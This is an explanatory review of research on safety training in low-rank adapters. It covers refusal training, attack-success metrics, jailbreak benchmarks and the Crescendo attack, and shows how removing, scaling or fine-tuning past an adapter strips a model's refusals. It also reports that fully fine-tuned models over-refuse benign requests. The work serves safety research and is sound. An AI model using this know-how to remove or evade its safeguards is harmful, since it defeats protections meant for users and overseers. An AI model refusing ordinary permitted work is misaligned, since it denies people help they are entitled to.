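# How safety behaviour trained into low-rank adapters is lost when the adapters are removed, merged or fine-tuned further

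## Low-rank adapters, refusal training and the question of separateness

A low-rank adapter is a small set of trained numbers that changes how a large language model behaves without altering the model's original weights. Developers mostly use adapters to specialise a model in a field such as medicine, law or programming, because an adapter takes little computing power to train and is small enough to share as a separate file. Adapters can also teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but this refusal may weaken or disappear in routine use, when an operator runs the model without the adapter, combines it with other adapters, or trains the model further on new material. How much refusal survives matters to anyone who deploys such a model, and also to the theoretical question of whether safety and capability occupy different parts of a network.

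The question matters more in practice now that people share adapters publicly. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) compares this sharing to a software supply chain. Practitioners cannot inspect the data a stranger used to train the adapter they download, and that adapter may determine whether the combined model refuses any requests at all.

### The adapter formula

A language model represents each word or word fragment (a token) as a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes these vectors through a series of layers. Much of the computation in each layer is multiplication by weight matrices, which are tables of numbers learned in training. A matrix W turns an input vector x into the output vector Wx. Pretraining on a very large body of text gives the weights their first useful values, and fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, more specific dataset.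 Full fine-tuning can change every entry of every matrix, so each specialised version of the model is as large as the original.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to leave the original matrix alone and train only a correction to it. (LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation.) Their hypothesis was that the change fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix is much simpler than the matrix itself, so that the product of two thin matrices can express it well enough. With their scaling factor written out, the adapted matrix is

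W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is the original matrix, with d rows and k columns, and it stays frozen during training. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer chooses the rank r, which is far smaller than d and k, and the constant α, which scales the product BA. The added term, (α/r)BA, is called the update and written ΔW. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so ΔW is zero at first and the model behaves exactly as it did before the adapter was added.

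A common size for a weight matrix in models of seven or eight billion parameters is 4,096 by 4,096, or 16,777,216 entries. A rank-8 adapter for that matrix has two smaller matrices, B (4,096 × 8) and A (8 × 4,096), with 65,536 entries in total to train and store, or 0.39% of the original number. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on only two kinds of matrix and reduced the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

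A low-rank adapter reduces the number of values that must be trained and stored, but it can still change every entry in the weight matrix. The product BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with 16.8 million entries. Low rank restricts the pattern of the changes. Here, a direction is a particular combination of the 4,096 numbers in a vector, and a subspace is everything that can be made by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. A rank-8 update responds only to the part of an input that lies in a subspace of at most eight dimensions, and it can change the output only within another subspace of at most eight dimensions.

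Safety adapters differ considerably in their settings. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) mostly used rank 8 with α at 16, which multiplies BA by 2. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) used rank 32 with α at 4, which multiplies BA by one eighth. These multipliers alone do not show which update is larger, because training also determines the size of the values in A and B. A and B are also not unique, since doubling one and halving the other leaves BA unchanged, so Arazzi and colleagues compare the directions of adapters using BA rather than A and B separately.

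### Training a model to refuse

A pretrained model has learned to continue text, and nothing in that task requires it to turn down a dangerous request. Refusal training supplies the missing examples. The simpler method is supervised fine-tuning, in which each training example pairs a harmful request x with a safe response y. Training minimises the loss

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the t-th token of the safe response and p is the probability the model gives it, in view of the request and the tokens already written. Lowering the loss makes the safe response more likely. When the developer trains an adapter, only A and B move in answer to it.

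The content of the safety examples varies between studies. Mou and colleagues used about 4,000 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's refusals) paired with safe responses written by GPT-4, and added no general material when training their adapters. Entesari and Fazlyab used 5,000 question-and-answer pairs labelled "safe" in the public dataset BeaverTails, where a safe answer is not necessarily a refusal. Arazzi and colleagues mixed safety examples into domain data, so that a single adapter learned both refusal and a subject such as medicine.

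The other method works from preference pairs. Each request comes with a safe and an unsafe response, and the model learns to favour the first over the second. Developers used to do this in two stages, training a separate reward model to score responses and then applying reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss can do the job. For a safe response y⁺ and an unsafe response y⁻ it is

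−log σ( β log [p(y⁺|x) / p_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [p(y⁻|x) / p_ref(y⁻|x)] )

Here p_ref is the probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range 0 to 1. Each bracket measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. The loss falls as the safe response becomes more likely relative to the unsafe one. The constant β controls how closely the trained model stays to the reference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the loss imposes this constraint implicitly, through p_ref. With a new adapter, the reference needs no extra storage because the frozen W₀ is already the model from before training.

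### Attack success rate and harmful score

Attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model answers instead of refusing, so a lower rate means a safer model. With thousands of responses to check, researchers use software to decide which ones count as answers. Mou and colleagues pass each response to Llama Guard 2, a language model trained to label text "safe" or "unsafe", and report the percentage labelled unsafe. Arazzi and colleagues average the results of three automated checks: a later version of Llama Guard, a second safety classifier, and a keyword search for refusal wording.

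These judges can give very different results for the same responses. For task adapters trained without safety data on Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate was 66.9%, 60.6% or 90.4%, depending on the judge. The highest figure comes from the keyword check, which counts any response without refusal wording as a successful attack, even if the response is useless. Arazzi and colleagues describe one model that answered harmful legal questions with irrelevant statutory text, which is not a refusal but would be little help to someone planning a crime.

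Harmful score is the share of outputs that a moderation classifier marks unsafe. The usual classifier comes from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It judges the question and answer together, so a dangerous question counts as harmless if the answer defuses it. Entesari and Fazlyab compute the score on 700 harmful prompts kept out of training, with a cut-off of 0.4 on the classifier's output. What Mou and colleagues call "attack success rate" is very close to a harmful score. Results can be compared safely enough within one study, but comparing raw percentages between studies needs care.

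Both measures also miss erosion that has not yet changed an answer. Entesari and Fazlyab use a finer measure during training, tracking how much the supervised loss on each safe response rises relative to a reference model. They point out that the average rise over a set of prompts can stay small even when the loss rises sharply for a minority of them.

### Detaching, merging and further fine-tuning

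Detaching an adapter means running the model without it, which returns each matrix from W₀ + ΔW to W₀. This is routine. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, a guide to the company's widely used adapter software, gives one command to unload adapters and another to delete them. The company's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes a third, which disables all attached adapters but keeps them in memory.

Merging combines two or more adapters into one set of weights. In the simplest case the result is W₀ + λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂, where the operator chooses the coefficients λ₁ and λ₂. Hugging Face's example uses 0.7 and 0.3. A safety update may therefore be scaled down and combined with a task update that was trained without it.

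Further fine-tuning is any training after the safety training, whether it continues in the same A and B or starts a new adapter. The new data may be harmless or hostile. Entesari and Fazlyab, for example, train on 1,000 examples. In their main experiment, half are harmful questions with harmful answers, and the rest come from a task such as sentiment classification.

Folding in, which is distinct from merging, permanently adds a single adapter's update to the weights of the model it was trained on, giving W₁ = W₀ + ΔW. Apart from rounding, the model computes the same outputs as with the adapter attached, because (W₀ + ΔW)x equals W₀x + ΔWx. Developers fold adapters in for speed, or to give later training a fixed starting point. The literature uses "merge" for both operations. Hu and colleagues write of merging the trained matrices with the frozen weights, Entesari and Fazlyab write of merging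 the safety adapter before the next stage of training, and Hugging Face's command for folding in is "merge_and_unload".

Merging the safety adapter into the weights affects what an operator can later undo. An operator who has a copy of A and B can subtract the update and recover W₀. Without that copy or a copy of W₀, the operator can no longer remove the safety update as a unit, and detaching any adapter added later only restores W₁, which still contains the safety update.

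### Two starting points

The effect of a safety adapter depends on the model it is attached to. A base model has been pretrained but not trained to refuse. Arazzi and colleagues deliberately chose seven base models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and assumed that these models would not refuse on their own, so that the adapter alone would determine whether the combined model refused. Attacks succeeded 69.8% of the time when the adapters were trained only on domain data, compared with 1.4% when the training data included safety examples.

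An instruction-tuned model has usually learned to refuse harmful requests, and a safety adapter adds to whatever tendency to refuse it already has. Mou and colleagues start from instruction-tuned models, in which this tendency varies greatly. Before any further training, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave unsafe responses to 18.3% and 56.7% of the prompts in WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak attempts.

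Detaching a safety adapter from a base model therefore removes all the refusal that training had supplied, whereas detaching one from an instruction-tuned model leaves the weaker refusal that the model had before. This difference also makes the effects of merging and further fine-tuning harder to interpret. When Arazzi and colleagues tested task adapters trained without safety data, attack success averaged 71.4% on base models and 54.1% on instruction-tuned ones. The 17-point gap is at best a rough estimate of the refusal that the underlying models still provided, since the adapters came from separate training runs. But it is large enough that researchers studying an instruction-tuned model cannot simply attribute surviving refusal to the safety adapter.

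### Three claims about separateness

Structural separateness is the claim that safety and capability depend on different parts or directions of a network, so one can change without the other. Mou and colleagues defend a version of this claim, describing their adapters as "plug-and play" and "performance-preserving" patches that occupy a subspace nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to the one the original model uses. Their description combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence.

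In the weakest sense, the safety update is separate because it is stored in its own file, apart from the original weights W₀. This is true of any adapter, whatever it was trained to do, until someone merges it into W₀. Separate storage also keeps the update apart only from W₀, not from other things the adapter learned. If an adapter learned medicine and refusal from one mixed dataset, the same matrices A and B hold both.

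A stronger claim, about behaviour, is that safety can change while capability does not. Testing it requires measuring attack success or harmful score alongside scores on ordinary tasks. Mou and colleagues use tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and conversation, and count a relative change of less than 2% as no loss. The claim needs testing in both directions, because adding refusal might leave mathematical ability intact even if later training in mathematics weakens refusal.

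The last claim is that safety uses its own directions in the weights. Mou and colleagues test this with singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into perpendicular input directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix responds to each. Let the columns of V₀ be the strongest input directions of the original weights W₀, and those of V_Δ the strongest input directions of the update ΔW. The two subspaces are orthogonal when every direction in one set is perpendicular to every direction in the other, or V_Δᵀ V₀ = 0. Ideally, W₀ would then barely respond to inputs in the update's directions, and ΔW would barely respond to inputs in the original model's directions. The comparison has to be limited to the strongest few directions, eight in most of their measurements, because the complete set for a typical weight matrix spans the whole input space.

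None of these claims implies the next. A separately stored update may share all its important directions with W₀. Two updates that respond to different inputs still add their results into the same output vector, which every later layer processes. Perpendicular input directions in one matrix therefore do not by themselves determine how the whole model behaves.

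## What safety training in an adapter achieves, and what it costs in capability

Most of the evidence that safety can change while capability stays the same comes from experiments that train one model in several ways and compare the results. Mou and colleagues ran one of the most detailed, using the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. These models already refused some harmful requests.

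### Adapters against full-parameter training

Mou and colleagues trained each model in six ways, combining two methods with three setups. The methods were supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), both using the same 4,000 or so prompts, which covered 15 types of jailbreak. The setups were training all the weights on safety data alone, training all the weights on safety data plus 12,000 general examples, and training an adapter on safety data alone. The attack tests came from other collections, so a model could not pass them by memorising its training prompts.

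The results for Llama-3.1-8B show the contrast most clearly:

| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak (%) | Conversation, MT-Bench (of 10) | Knowledge, MMLU (%) | Mathematics, MATH-500 (%) | Code, HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (instruction-tuned model) | 18.30 | 7.43 | 54.48 | 45.8 | 68.63 |
| Supervised, all weights, safety data | 0.05 | 6.06 | 9.34 | 32.6 | 66.28 |
| Supervised, all weights, mixed data | 15.30 | 7.10 | 63.41 | 42.0 | 64.63 |
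| Supervised, adapter, safety data | 0.45 | 7.31 | 53.49 | 45.6 | 68.40 |
| DPO, all weights, safety data | 6.45 | 7.37 | 11.83 | 45.8 | 67.40 |
| DPO, all weights, mixed data | 21.15 | 7.45 | 54.98 | 47.4 | 64.51 |
| DPO, adapter, safety data | 11.15 | 7.58 | 54.40 | 46.2 | 67.79 |

The supervised adapter cut attack success from 18.30% to 0.45%, and no capability score fell by as much as 2% of its starting value. Training all the weights on the same data made the model slightly safer, but MMLU fell to 9.34. General data restored MMLU to a higher level than before but removed most of the safety gain. Preference training in an adapter did little harm to capability but improved safety much less.

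Mou and colleagues looked for a better data mixture for full-parameter training. They tried three general datasets, then varied the amount of general data from 4,000 to 20,000 examples. More general data protected capability but weakened the safety gain, and no mixture they tried avoided this trade-off. The adapter is appealing in practice because it needed no such search.

Results for the other models were mixed. On Qwen2.5-7B, the supervised adapter lowered attack success from 40.05% to 7.80%, again with every capability loss under 2%. On Mistral-7B, it lowered attack success from 56.70% to 7.15%, but the MMLU score fell by 6.1% and the conversation score by 5.3%. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 5.1% of its mathematics score and 3.0% of its MMLU score. The adapter therefore preserved capability in two of the four models by the researchers' own 2% threshold.

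Using an adapter does not guarantee a small loss of capability. When Mou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B adapters on 4,000 examples from finance or programming, general performance fell more noticeably than with the safety adapter. They attribute the difference to the safety update being closer to perpendicular to the original weights. This explanation depends on measurements of the weights.

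Some of the advantage over full-parameter training may come from how strongly each method trained the model. The adapters used a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times higher than the full-parameter runs, because the researchers found that adapters learned slowly at lower rates and full models forgot too much at higher ones. That is a sensible way to compare two training recipes, but it does not isolate the effect of low rank. The supervised adapter was also less safe than the model fully trained on the same data. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, attack success was 7.80% with the adapter and 0.05% with full training. If full training had stopped at 7.80%, the model might have kept more of its capability. The study also did not train an adapter on mixed data, which would have separated the adapter's effect from the data's.

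### How much of the lost capability is refusal

The fall in MMLU score from 54.48 to 9.34 does not necessarily mean that the model lost general knowledge, because the test could not distinguish ignorance from refusal. Mou and colleagues asked for a letter from A to D and gave credit only if the answer began with the correct option. Refusals and correct answers that followed an introductory sentence both scored zero.

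Random guessing on four options would score about 25%. If the fully trained Llama model did at least that well on the questions where it gave a letter, it must have failed to give one on at least about 63% of the test. The preference-trained model's MMLU score of 11.83 is also unlikely to mean that it had forgotten most of what it knew, because it solved exactly as many mathematics problems as the original model and lost little more than a point in programming.

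Manual inspection by Mou and colleagues supports this reading, as they report that the models with all their weights trained frequently refused benign instructions. But refusal is probably not the whole explanation, because in one example the preference-trained Llama model broke the required format of a multiple-choice question and also chose the wrong answer. The supervised Llama model's mathematics score fell from 45.8 to 32.6. Preference training on all of Mistral's weights did more damage, cutting its programming score from 40.24 to 21.70 and its conversation score from 6.55 to 2.04. The paper gives no count of refusals, so we can't tell how much of these losses was due to forgetting.

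If most of the capability loss came from refusals, full-parameter training left much of the model's knowledge in place but taught it to refuse too widely. The adapter's advantage would then be that the model refuses more selectively. Operators would still want that, but it would be weaker evidence that safety and capability occupy different parts of the network.

### Adding safety in rounds

Developers usually find new jailbreaks after a model is in use, so Mou and colleagues also tested repeated patching. They divided the 15 jailbreak types into three groups and introduced one group per round. Supervised training of adapters cut Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate from 18.30% to 10.80%, then 5.75%, then 1.50%, while MMLU stayed between 53.5 and 54.1. Preference training of all the weights, used for comparison, ended with an attack success rate of 8.65% and lowered MMLU to 44.65. On Qwen2.5-7B,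 the final attack success rate was 14.55% with the adapter and 21.35% with preference training, and neither method reduced capability much.

This comparison changes both the training method and the number of parameters trained, since it sets supervised adapters against full-parameter preference training. The earlier results suggest that supervised training alone accounts for part of the safety advantage. Patching was also less effective than training on all 15 types together, which had brought Llama to 0.45% and Qwen to 7.80%. Llama's conversation score fell gradually by 3.6% over the three rounds, a small loss that might continue over a longer series. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would adapt to each patch, whereas their attacks came from a fixed set. Every round also gave the model more safety training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a patch would survive training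 on something else.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Safety training often damages this ability, which researchers call the "safety tax". In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tested whether doing the safety training in an adapter could avoid this damage. They used open reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which were good at mathematics and programming but answered many harmful requests.

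The safety data paired harmful requests with the same one-line thought ("I should not answer this question!") followed by a refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained either all the weights for five passes through the data or an adapter for ten, at the same learning rate. They measured safety on StrongREJECT, a set of about 310 prohibited requests, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. They measured capability on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and two programming benchmarks, sampling eight answers to each question and averaging the share that were correct.

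Adapters made the models about as safe as full-parameter training did and kept most of their accuracy, which full-parameter training clearly reduced. At 7 billion parameters, the best adapter checkpoints matched or slightly exceeded the original model in mathematics and programming, did slightly worse in science, and scored about 0.03 lower than full training on a safety scale from 0 to 1. At 14 billion parameters, the adapter-trained model matched full training on safety but had a small, persistent drop in reasoning.

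Xue and Mirzasoleiman evaluated a checkpoint after every pass through the data, and the checkpoints from full fine-tuning were less accurate than the adapters at similar levels of safety. This is some evidence that full fine-tuning didn't lose accuracy just because it ran too long. But the first checkpoint came after a complete pass, so a good stopping point could have come earlier. Picking the best checkpoint after seeing the test results also slightly favours the adapters, because they had ten checkpoints and full fine-tuning had five.

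Refusal accounts for some of the lost accuracy here too. Xue and Mirzasoleiman note that a fully trained model often refused ordinary programming questions. The standard test software had hidden this by starting each answer with a sentence introducing a Python script, which in effect forced the model to write code. They suspect that this explains the high programming scores earlier work reported for a fully trained model, which would mean the model could still program but had learned to decline. They removed the introductory sentence from their own tests.

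Xue and Mirzasoleiman also tested how much of the network the adapter needs to change. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately. Adapters on the feed-forward part alone did as well as adapters on both. A rank-1 adapter on just one of the three feed-forward matrices, the "up projection", was often as good as adapters on all three and did better on programming. An adapter on the "down projection" alone was noticeably worse. In the 14-billion-parameter model, adapting only layers 17 to 32 gave nearly the same balance of safety and reasoning as adapting all 48 layers, while adapting an earlier or later block of 16 gave a worse balance.

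These rank-1 results show that a very small change can make a reasoning model refuse, but not that the original model's safety behaviour comes from the parts of the model that were changed.

### Why a small update might spare a complex ability

Xue and Mirzasoleiman offer a theory for why this works, using a model reduced to one matrix. The original task requires the matrix Θ_base, and the new task requires Θ_ft. The inputs for each task have their signal in that task's own subspace, with a little noise in the remaining directions. Training starts from Θ_base and uses only data from the new task.

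Full-parameter training does badly on the original task in this setting, even though the two tasks use perpendicular directions. The original task's directions contain only noise in the new data, so training to completion sets the weights in those directions to zero. The error on the original task then rises to at least C, the error of a model that always outputs zero.

An adapter of rank r can change only r directions. It first uses as many as the new task needs, a number written r_ft, because those reduce the error most. If any are left over, training uses them to erase the strongest directions of the original task. With Δ for the number left over, the damage is limited by

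error on the original task ≤ C · Δ / intdim(Θ_base) + a negligible term

The intrinsic dimension, intdim, is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It is close to 1 when one direction dominates and grows as more directions contribute substantially. In the simulations that accompany the theory, the original task had an intrinsic dimension of 1.2, 15.5 or 118.5. With three surplus directions, the bound would limit the error to about 2.5% of C when the dimension is 118.5 and 19% when it is 15.5, but would give no protection when it is 1.2. A second result is that an adapter is too small to learn a new task whose intrinsic dimension is far above r.

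Under the theory, an adapter works well on a language model when the new behaviour is simple and the ability to be preserved is complex. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that reasoning is complex and that refusal is simple, citing earlier findings that one or a few directions in a model's internal activity can control refusal. They did not measure the intrinsic dimension of either. The theory also assumes that the two tasks use perpendicular directions, so it can explain how an adapter avoids damage if safety and capability are separate, but it cannot be evidence that they are separate.

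They tested the prediction on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model without special reasoning training, and measured capability with three language-understanding tasks. The adapter's advantage disappeared. They suggest that following instructions is a simpler ability than reasoning and so easier to damage. This seems to conflict with the results of Mou and colleagues, whose adapters worked well on several instruction-tuned models. The two findings may be compatible, because those models were about five to nine times larger and their capability tests included competition mathematics. But the Qwen2 test changed the model's size, the type of model and the capability tasks together, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

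### Does the rank matter?

High ranks did not help safety in either study. Mou and colleagues found that very large ranks weakened the safety gain, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that safety dropped markedly between rank 4 and rank 64. The results for low ranks differed. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that rank 1 was enough and often best, since reasoning declined slightly as the rank rose. Mou and colleagues found that very small ranks reduced capability somewhat more, and their 14-billion-parameter model did best at rank 16.

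The training data may explain part of this. A single stock refusal is probably easier to express in one direction than the varied safe responses that GPT-4 wrote for 15 kinds of jailbreak. The scaling factor α, which both papers give as 16, may also contribute. If α stayed the same as the rank changed, the multiplier α/r was 16 at rank 1 and only 0.25 at rank 64. The high-rank adapters may then have learned refusal less well because their updates grew more slowly, regardless of how many directions they had available. Until someone varies rank and scale separately, "rank 1 is sufficient" is a finding about one training setup and weak evidence that safety itself has one dimension.

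### Paired adapters on base models

In the experiments described so far, some of the refusals may have come from the underlying model. Arazzi and colleagues removed most of that uncertainty by starting from base models. They collected ten datasets in each of eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry, and trained a rank-32 adapter on each dataset. They then trained a second version of each adapter on the same data mixed with PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset.

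On pairs that the researchers had set aside for testing, attacks succeeded 69.8% of the time with the ordinary adapters and 1.4% of the time with their twins. Attack success with the ordinary adapters varied little between models, from about 64% to 73%. Without Qwen2.5-7B, the average for the twins would be about 0.4%. On that model, Llama Guard marked 19.1% of responses unsafe, while the other two judges marked about 1%.

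The twins shared a base model, a field dataset and a rank, so the safety examples were the only planned difference between them. The base model also had little refusal behaviour of its own, though perhaps some, whereas Arazzi and colleagues assumed it had none. A keyword search found refusal wording in 8% to 20% of the responses from models with ordinary adapters. A further experiment makes their assumption more credible. On the four smaller models, they trained field adapters with a penalty for moving away from the base model's behaviour. If the base model had been refusing harmful requests, the penalty should have preserved some of those refusals. Attack success was 71.2% with the penalty and 71.4% without it, so nearly all the refusal in the safer models must have come from the adapter.

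The loss in capability was again modest. The twins' accuracy was 2.8 percentage points lower on average, with single models ranging from 6.9 points lower to 1.9 points higher. The test had only 160 questions, and the margins of error, about two to three points, were too wide to determine the change for any one model.

### Low cost is not durability

All these tests used the adapter at full strength, before any merging with another adapter or training on an unrelated task. The training loss rewards safe responses at one setting of the weights, W₀ + ΔW. It has no term for responses when the update is halved or a second update changes the same matrices. Two adapters could therefore have the same attack success rate and MMLU score but lose their refusals at very different speeds.

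In the reasoning study, Xue and Mirzasoleiman add safety training last because training a model to reason often makes it less safe, even when it was safe to begin with. This is a reason for caution, because safety training added at the end with little loss of capability can still be undone by later training. The earlier safety training in those cases was in the model's own weights, however, so they do not show whether safety training in an adapter would last.

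## Detaching the adapter or turning down its strength

Detaching a safety adapter undoes its training exactly. It drops the second term from W₀x + ΔWx in every adapted matrix, and because W₀ stayed frozen, the whole model returns to its earlier behaviour. If the operator has folded the update in, subtracting it gives the same result, apart from rounding:

(W₀ + ΔW) − ΔW = W₀

Detaching an adapter or turning down its strength works the same way whatever ΔW does. An adapter trained on refusals can be removed as completely as one trained on tax law or random text.

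Safety training can be removed even when the update is not low-rank. If a developer trains all the weights for safety, changing them from W₀ to W₁, anyone who holds both checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) can subtract the update, W₁ − W₀, or just load the older checkpoint. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that full-parameter safety training spread the change over many directions in most layers. Subtraction removes such an update as completely as it removes a rank-8 one. Low rank only makes removal more convenient, because the operator leaves out a small file instead of keeping a second full-size copy of the model.

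### What goes with the adapter

Detaching the adapter restores the model as it was before safety training, so any before-and-after comparison of a safety adapter also measures the effect of detaching it.

Detaching a safety adapter from a base model removes all the model's refusal. The closest measurement of this is in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which used DPO to train a low-rank adapter on Zephyr-7B, a model that follows instructions but has had no explicit safety training. The model's safety score on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, was 66% with the adapter and 15% without it. Detaching the adapter also removed its side effects on ordinary tasks, raising the MT-Bench score from 6.37 to 7.07 and the MMLU score from 45.99 to 51.20.

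Removing a safety adapter from an instruction-tuned model returns refusal to its earlier level. *CLEAR* (2026) trained a safety adapter on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Attack success was 0% with the adapter and 32.25% without it, so the underlying model still resisted about two-thirds of the requests. On Gemma-2-2B-it, a smaller instruction-tuned model, the figures were 1.0% and 9.5%. Both models scored about eight percentage points higher without the adapter on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

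The size of the fall depends on the test. For the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the researchers counted a response as a refusal only if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". Gemma refused 88.5% of these prompts with the adapter and 48.5% without it, a much larger drop than on HarmBench. Llama refused slightly more without the adapter (88.5%) than with it (82.5%). This may be because some of the safe responses in the training data redirected the user or gave general safety advice, which this check would count as compliance.

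Some adapters learn safety and a subject together, like the safer adapters that Arazzi and colleagues trained on base models. Detaching one would remove both the refusals and whatever the adapter had added in medicine or law. Arazzi and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from the algebra. An operator who wanted the medical skill without the refusals would have to train a second adapter on the medical data alone, because no part of the mixed update is marked as the refusal part. Swapping the mixed adapter for the medical one would change the weights by ΔW_medical − ΔW_mixed, a far more selective edit than detaching.

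Detaching an adapter removes whatever its training run taught. In the Zephyr experiment, it seems to remove safety specifically because that run taught mostly safety. With Llama, all the refusal learned in earlier training remains, and detaching a mixed adapter removes both refusal and what the adapter learned about medicine.

If serving software silently failed to load a safety adapter, tests of ordinary ability would be a poor way to detect it, since Zephyr, Llama and Gemma all scored higher without their adapters. A missing mixed adapter would probably be easier to notice, because the model would also lose its specialist skill. None of these studies documents a case of such a loading failure.

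### Scaling the update

An operator can also keep the adapter attached and scale its update by a number s:

W(s) = W₀ + sΔW

At s = 0 the adapter is off, and at s = 1 it has the strength it had in training. In between, every direction in the update is still present, but weaker. Setting s to 0.5 for a mixed adapter halves the whole update, including what it learned about both medicine and refusal. The operator can reverse this at any time by raising s.

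Halving an adapter's strength, s, does not necessarily halve the number of refusals. For a given input, the adapter's contribution to each matrix's output is proportional to s, but later layers receive changed inputs and apply nonlinear functions to them. Standard training optimises the model's responses only at s = 1, so researchers have to measure how it behaves at s = 0.5.

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, come closest to measuring how safety behaviour changes with adapter strength. They trained one rank-4 adapter on about 18,000 synthetic documents based on Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it wants from its models. They trained a second on similar documents without the ethical content, then subtracted it from the first to cancel the effects of style and format. The training data contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks.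 Both adapters were trained on the base version of Qwen3.5-4B, but Lowet and Kurzeja attached the adapter produced by the subtraction to the instruction-tuned version, so detaching it would leave whatever refusal that model already had.

They tested the combined adapter at 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25 times its trained strength. As the strength rose, the model resisted more jailbreaks but also refused more harmless requests, and the trade-off was fairly smooth. At strength 1, the adapter cut the success rate of one pair of fixed jailbreak templates from 56% to under 2%. It was much less effective against Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over many turns. Crescendo succeeded 99% of the time without the adapter and 65% to 83% of the time with it, depending on the training run.

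The curve has no points between 0 and 0.5, so it is unclear whether refusal falls steadily or suddenly as the adapter's strength approaches zero. At strength 1, the adapter lowered scores on a programming benchmark by 19 to 22 percentage points, but Lowet and Kurzeja did not repeat that test at the other strengths. If turning the adapter down restored programming ability well before it weakened refusal, an operator could regain some of that ability while keeping most of the refusal. If the two changed together, turning the adapter down would be no more selective than detaching it.

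The same strength setting can also affect adapters quite differently. Across three training runs that differed only in their random seed, strength 1 raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts by 7 to 35 points, so an operator would have to calibrate each adapter separately.

Lowet and Kurzeja also found that changes in behaviour can be far from proportional to the adapter's strength. The adapter trained without ethical content weakened the model's defences against most single-turn attacks. They then ran it at strength −1, which reverses its change to every weight. This also weakened the defences, whereas a proportional effect would have strengthened them.

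An update does not have to be low-rank to be scaled or removed. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) interpolated between the weights of two models that had received different safety training. Attack success fell gradually as the weights moved from the weaker method to the stronger one, while accuracy on ordinary inputs held steady.

### Blending predictions instead of weights

The Disentangled Safety Adapters that Krishna and colleagues designed adjust safety at a different place in the model. A low-rank adapter changes the calculations inside the layers. A disentangled adapter is a separate module that runs alongside the main model and reads its internal vectors, but leaves the main model's own calculations alone. The two only come together at the end, when each has produced a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. With z for the list of scores, the combined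 prediction is

softmax[λ z_model + (1 − λ) z_adapter]

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At λ = 1 the main model decides alone, and at λ = 0 the adapter does, so a lower λ means stronger safety. A setting of 0.5 averages two finished predictions. Scaling a low-rank adapter to 0.5 instead gives one model with half the change in its weights, which makes a single prediction.

Krishna and colleagues compared two main designs with the ordinary low-rank adapter on Zephyr. They measured safety with StrongREJECT, on which a lower score means less useful help with harmful requests. The ordinary adapter cut the score by 93% and kept 90% of the model's conversation score. Blending its predictions with the original model's gave a smooth trade-off between the two scores but required running two models. One disentangled design copies the model's last two layers and trains only low-rank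 adapters inside the copies. It cut the StrongREJECT score by 86% and kept 92% of the conversation score, for about 6% more computation.

The other design, a much smaller side network, was harder to adjust. Krishna and colleagues trained it at λ = 0.5. Its best setting was 0.4, where it cut the StrongREJECT score by only 45%, and conversation quality fell quickly at lower values. Although λ can be set anywhere between 0 and 1, the model does not work well at every setting.

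### Setting the strength for each prompt

Most prompts are harmless, so an operator might prefer to use the safety adapter only when a prompt looks dangerous. Krishna and colleagues added a classifier that uses the main model unchanged on prompts it labels safe and switches to the adapter on the rest. With the small side network at λ = 0, this cut the StrongREJECT score by 93% and kept 98% of the conversation score.

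Some of the combination's apparent safety could come from poor writing, because StrongREJECT gives low scores to unhelpful answers and the side network produced poor text at low values of λ. The classifier presumably sent most of the conversation test's harmless prompts to the main model, so that test would not reveal the problem.

*CLEAR* scales a low-rank adapter in a similar way. The model first processes the prompt with the adapter off. A small network called a gate then converts some of the model's internal vectors into a score g between 0 and 1, and the model writes its whole answer with the weights W₀ + gΔW. The researchers trained the gate and the adapter together, so this adapter, unlike most, was trained at partial strength.

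On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gated adapter kept attack success on HarmBench to 0.5%. GSM8K accuracy was 73.5%, compared with 66.7% with the always-on adapter and 75.1% without an adapter. Gating did not improve MMLU accuracy, which was 63.6% with the gated adapter and 64.2% with the always-on one.

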